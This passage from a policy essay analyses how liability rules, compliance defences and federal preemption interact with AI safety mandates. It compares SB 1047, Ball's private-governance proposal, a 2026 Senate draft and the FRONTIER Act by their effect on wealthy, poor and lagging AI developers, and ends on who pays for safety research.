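A compliance defence can remove developers' incentive to do more than the mandate requires. In the example with two followers, the best policy was a basic floor with strict liability. If the legislature added a full compliance defence, the rich follower would no longer gain from adopting the full package. It would spend $50 million to meet the floor and owe no damages, instead of spending $200 million and expecting to pay $100 million in damages. The expected harm from its model would rise from $100 million to $300 million, and the victims would bear it.

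The start-up would not change its conduct, because the mandated minimum already determined it. The defence therefore does the most damage among companies wealthy enough for liability to have influenced them. It also stops leading companies from raising the standard of care for others, because a follower can defend itself by showing that it had the filter the law required, even if that filter is several years out of date.

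The defence also gives the industry more reason to weaken the floor through regulatory capture, because weakening a rule also reduces the industry's liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may choose to give compliant developers immunity, but they advise caution.

In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, the regulator judges whether each firm needs to take precautions. Officials in California, New York and Illinois make no such judgment about an AI model before its release, so the argument does not justify protecting a developer from liability just because it has filed the required documents. If obeying one of those states' laws ended liability, a follower could publish an honest plan to take no precautions and be better protected than it is now.

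A national law might have a similar effect even if Congress never meant to create a compliance defence. The American Constitution Society notes that federal laws overriding state safety requirements generally don't mention tort claims, and that the Supreme Court has let some of these laws block some claims, but generally not all. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, complains that companies have often persuaded courts to treat federal minimum standards as maximums too.

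*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) shows how this can happen. A driver injured in a 1987 Honda claimed that the car should have had an airbag. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), the override clause in the federal car safety law did not expressly displace such claims. The Supreme Court still blocked the driver's claim because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If Congress let AI developers choose their own safeguards, a follower might argue that a state jury could not penalise its choice.

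### Four designs

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have backed safety duties with liability. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball describes the bill as using negligence mainly to police harm from customers' misuse.

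The bill's threshold depended on the cost of training, so it would have covered a start-up with an expensive model but little revenue. California's present law largely exempts such a company. A follower that used leaders' published methods to train an equally dangerous model for $80 million would have escaped the bill's duties, though not ordinary negligence law. In the veto message, the governor made the related objection that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

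Ball proposes nearly the reverse arrangement, in which developers volunteer for supervision in return for protection from lawsuits. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that met a body's standards could not be sued in tort for harm that users caused by misusing its model. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud.

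The protection would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of its model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI. If a private body were too lenient, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. Ball also suggests milder versions, such as protecting developers only when an incident does less than $500 million of property damage, which would leave them liable for the $10 billion accident.

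However, protection from lawsuits is worth little to a follower that expects to lose little from them. Suppose a private body requires the $200 million safeguards, and the accident in the worked example would come from misuse. Under strict liability, a wealthy follower would join, because it would install the safeguards anyway and joining would save it the remaining $100 million of expected damages. A follower with $3 billion in assets would not join, because it expects to pay only $120 million if it stays out and installs nothing. Certification might still attract the poorer follower if its customers, such as hospitals and banks, refused to buy from uncertified developers.

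A bill that US senators were negotiating in September 2026 would have depended less on followers' wealth. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that the bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models.

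The threat of losing a $1 billion release would deter a poor follower as much as a rich one. But the Senate bill would apply only to the most advanced models, so a follower some months behind might be free to skip the required safeguards. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain catastrophic risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted in mid-September that the negotiators had published no text. It was therefore unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the federal duty, or whether the bill would override state tort claims. If it did, a developer that satisfied the commerce secretary would have little reason to do more.

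By the end of September the talks had stalled. Senate Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement, so the committee could not vote on a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Ya Libnan reported that President Trump had also hinted that he would not sign new rules for AI.

The remaining design is a mandate that leaves liability fully in place, as in Shavell's model. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, comes fairly close. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would override new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI but preserve "generally applicable laws", which should include ordinary tort law. It has three tiers of duties:

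- Every developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and undergo yearly audits.
- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether they have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

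The strictest duties would therefore fall mainly on leaders. Even for them, the bill defines catastrophic risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model with $1 billion of expected benefits and $400 million of expected harm would pass without the safeguards that would prevent $300 million of harm for $200 million. Strict liability would lead a wealthy developer to install them anyway. A poor follower would probably skip them, unless the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk and suspended its model. Ignoring such an order could cost $10 million a day.

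If Congress also passed Representative Trahan's strict liability bill, the draft CLAIM Act, American law would be closer to Shavell's combination. The law would still need a higher safety floor for small developers with dangerous models. The table compares how the four designs would affect different followers, assuming the mandate in the last row sets a real safety floor.

| Design | Wealthy follower | Poor follower | Follower behind the frontier | Can victims sue a developer that complied? |
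|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Must take reasonable care and risks damages | Must take reasonable care but has less to lose in court | Exempt from the bill if training costs $100 million or less | Yes, but they must prove negligence |
| Ball's private bodies | Likely to join | Little reason to join | Can join, but only fear of lawsuits or loss of customers would make it | Not for most misuse by users |
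| Senate draft | Government can block its release | Government can block its release | Probably exempt | Unclear |
| Mandate with full liability | Liability can push it above the floor | The floor holds it | Liable, but bound by the floor only if the law covers it | Yes |

Combining a mandate with full liability binds the widest range of followers, because a follower that escapes one remedy may still face the other. A follower that is just below the mandate's threshold and too poor to pay damages would escape both. Mandatory insurance could close part of this gap, but only if it covered developers below the threshold.

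### Who pays for the research?

None of the four designs would pay a leader for safety research that followers copy. SB 1047 came closest, because it would have set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which might have made some safety research cheaper.

Ball hopes a private body could pass safety findings between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing them directly. More followers would then learn about a good filter. But unless they paid for it, the leader would have no more reason to develop the next one, and might have less if sharing helped its rivals catch up. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to incorporate widely accepted safety practices into their frameworks, but its summary mentions no funding for inventing them. Leaders would still need prizes or subsidies of the kind Weil suggests.
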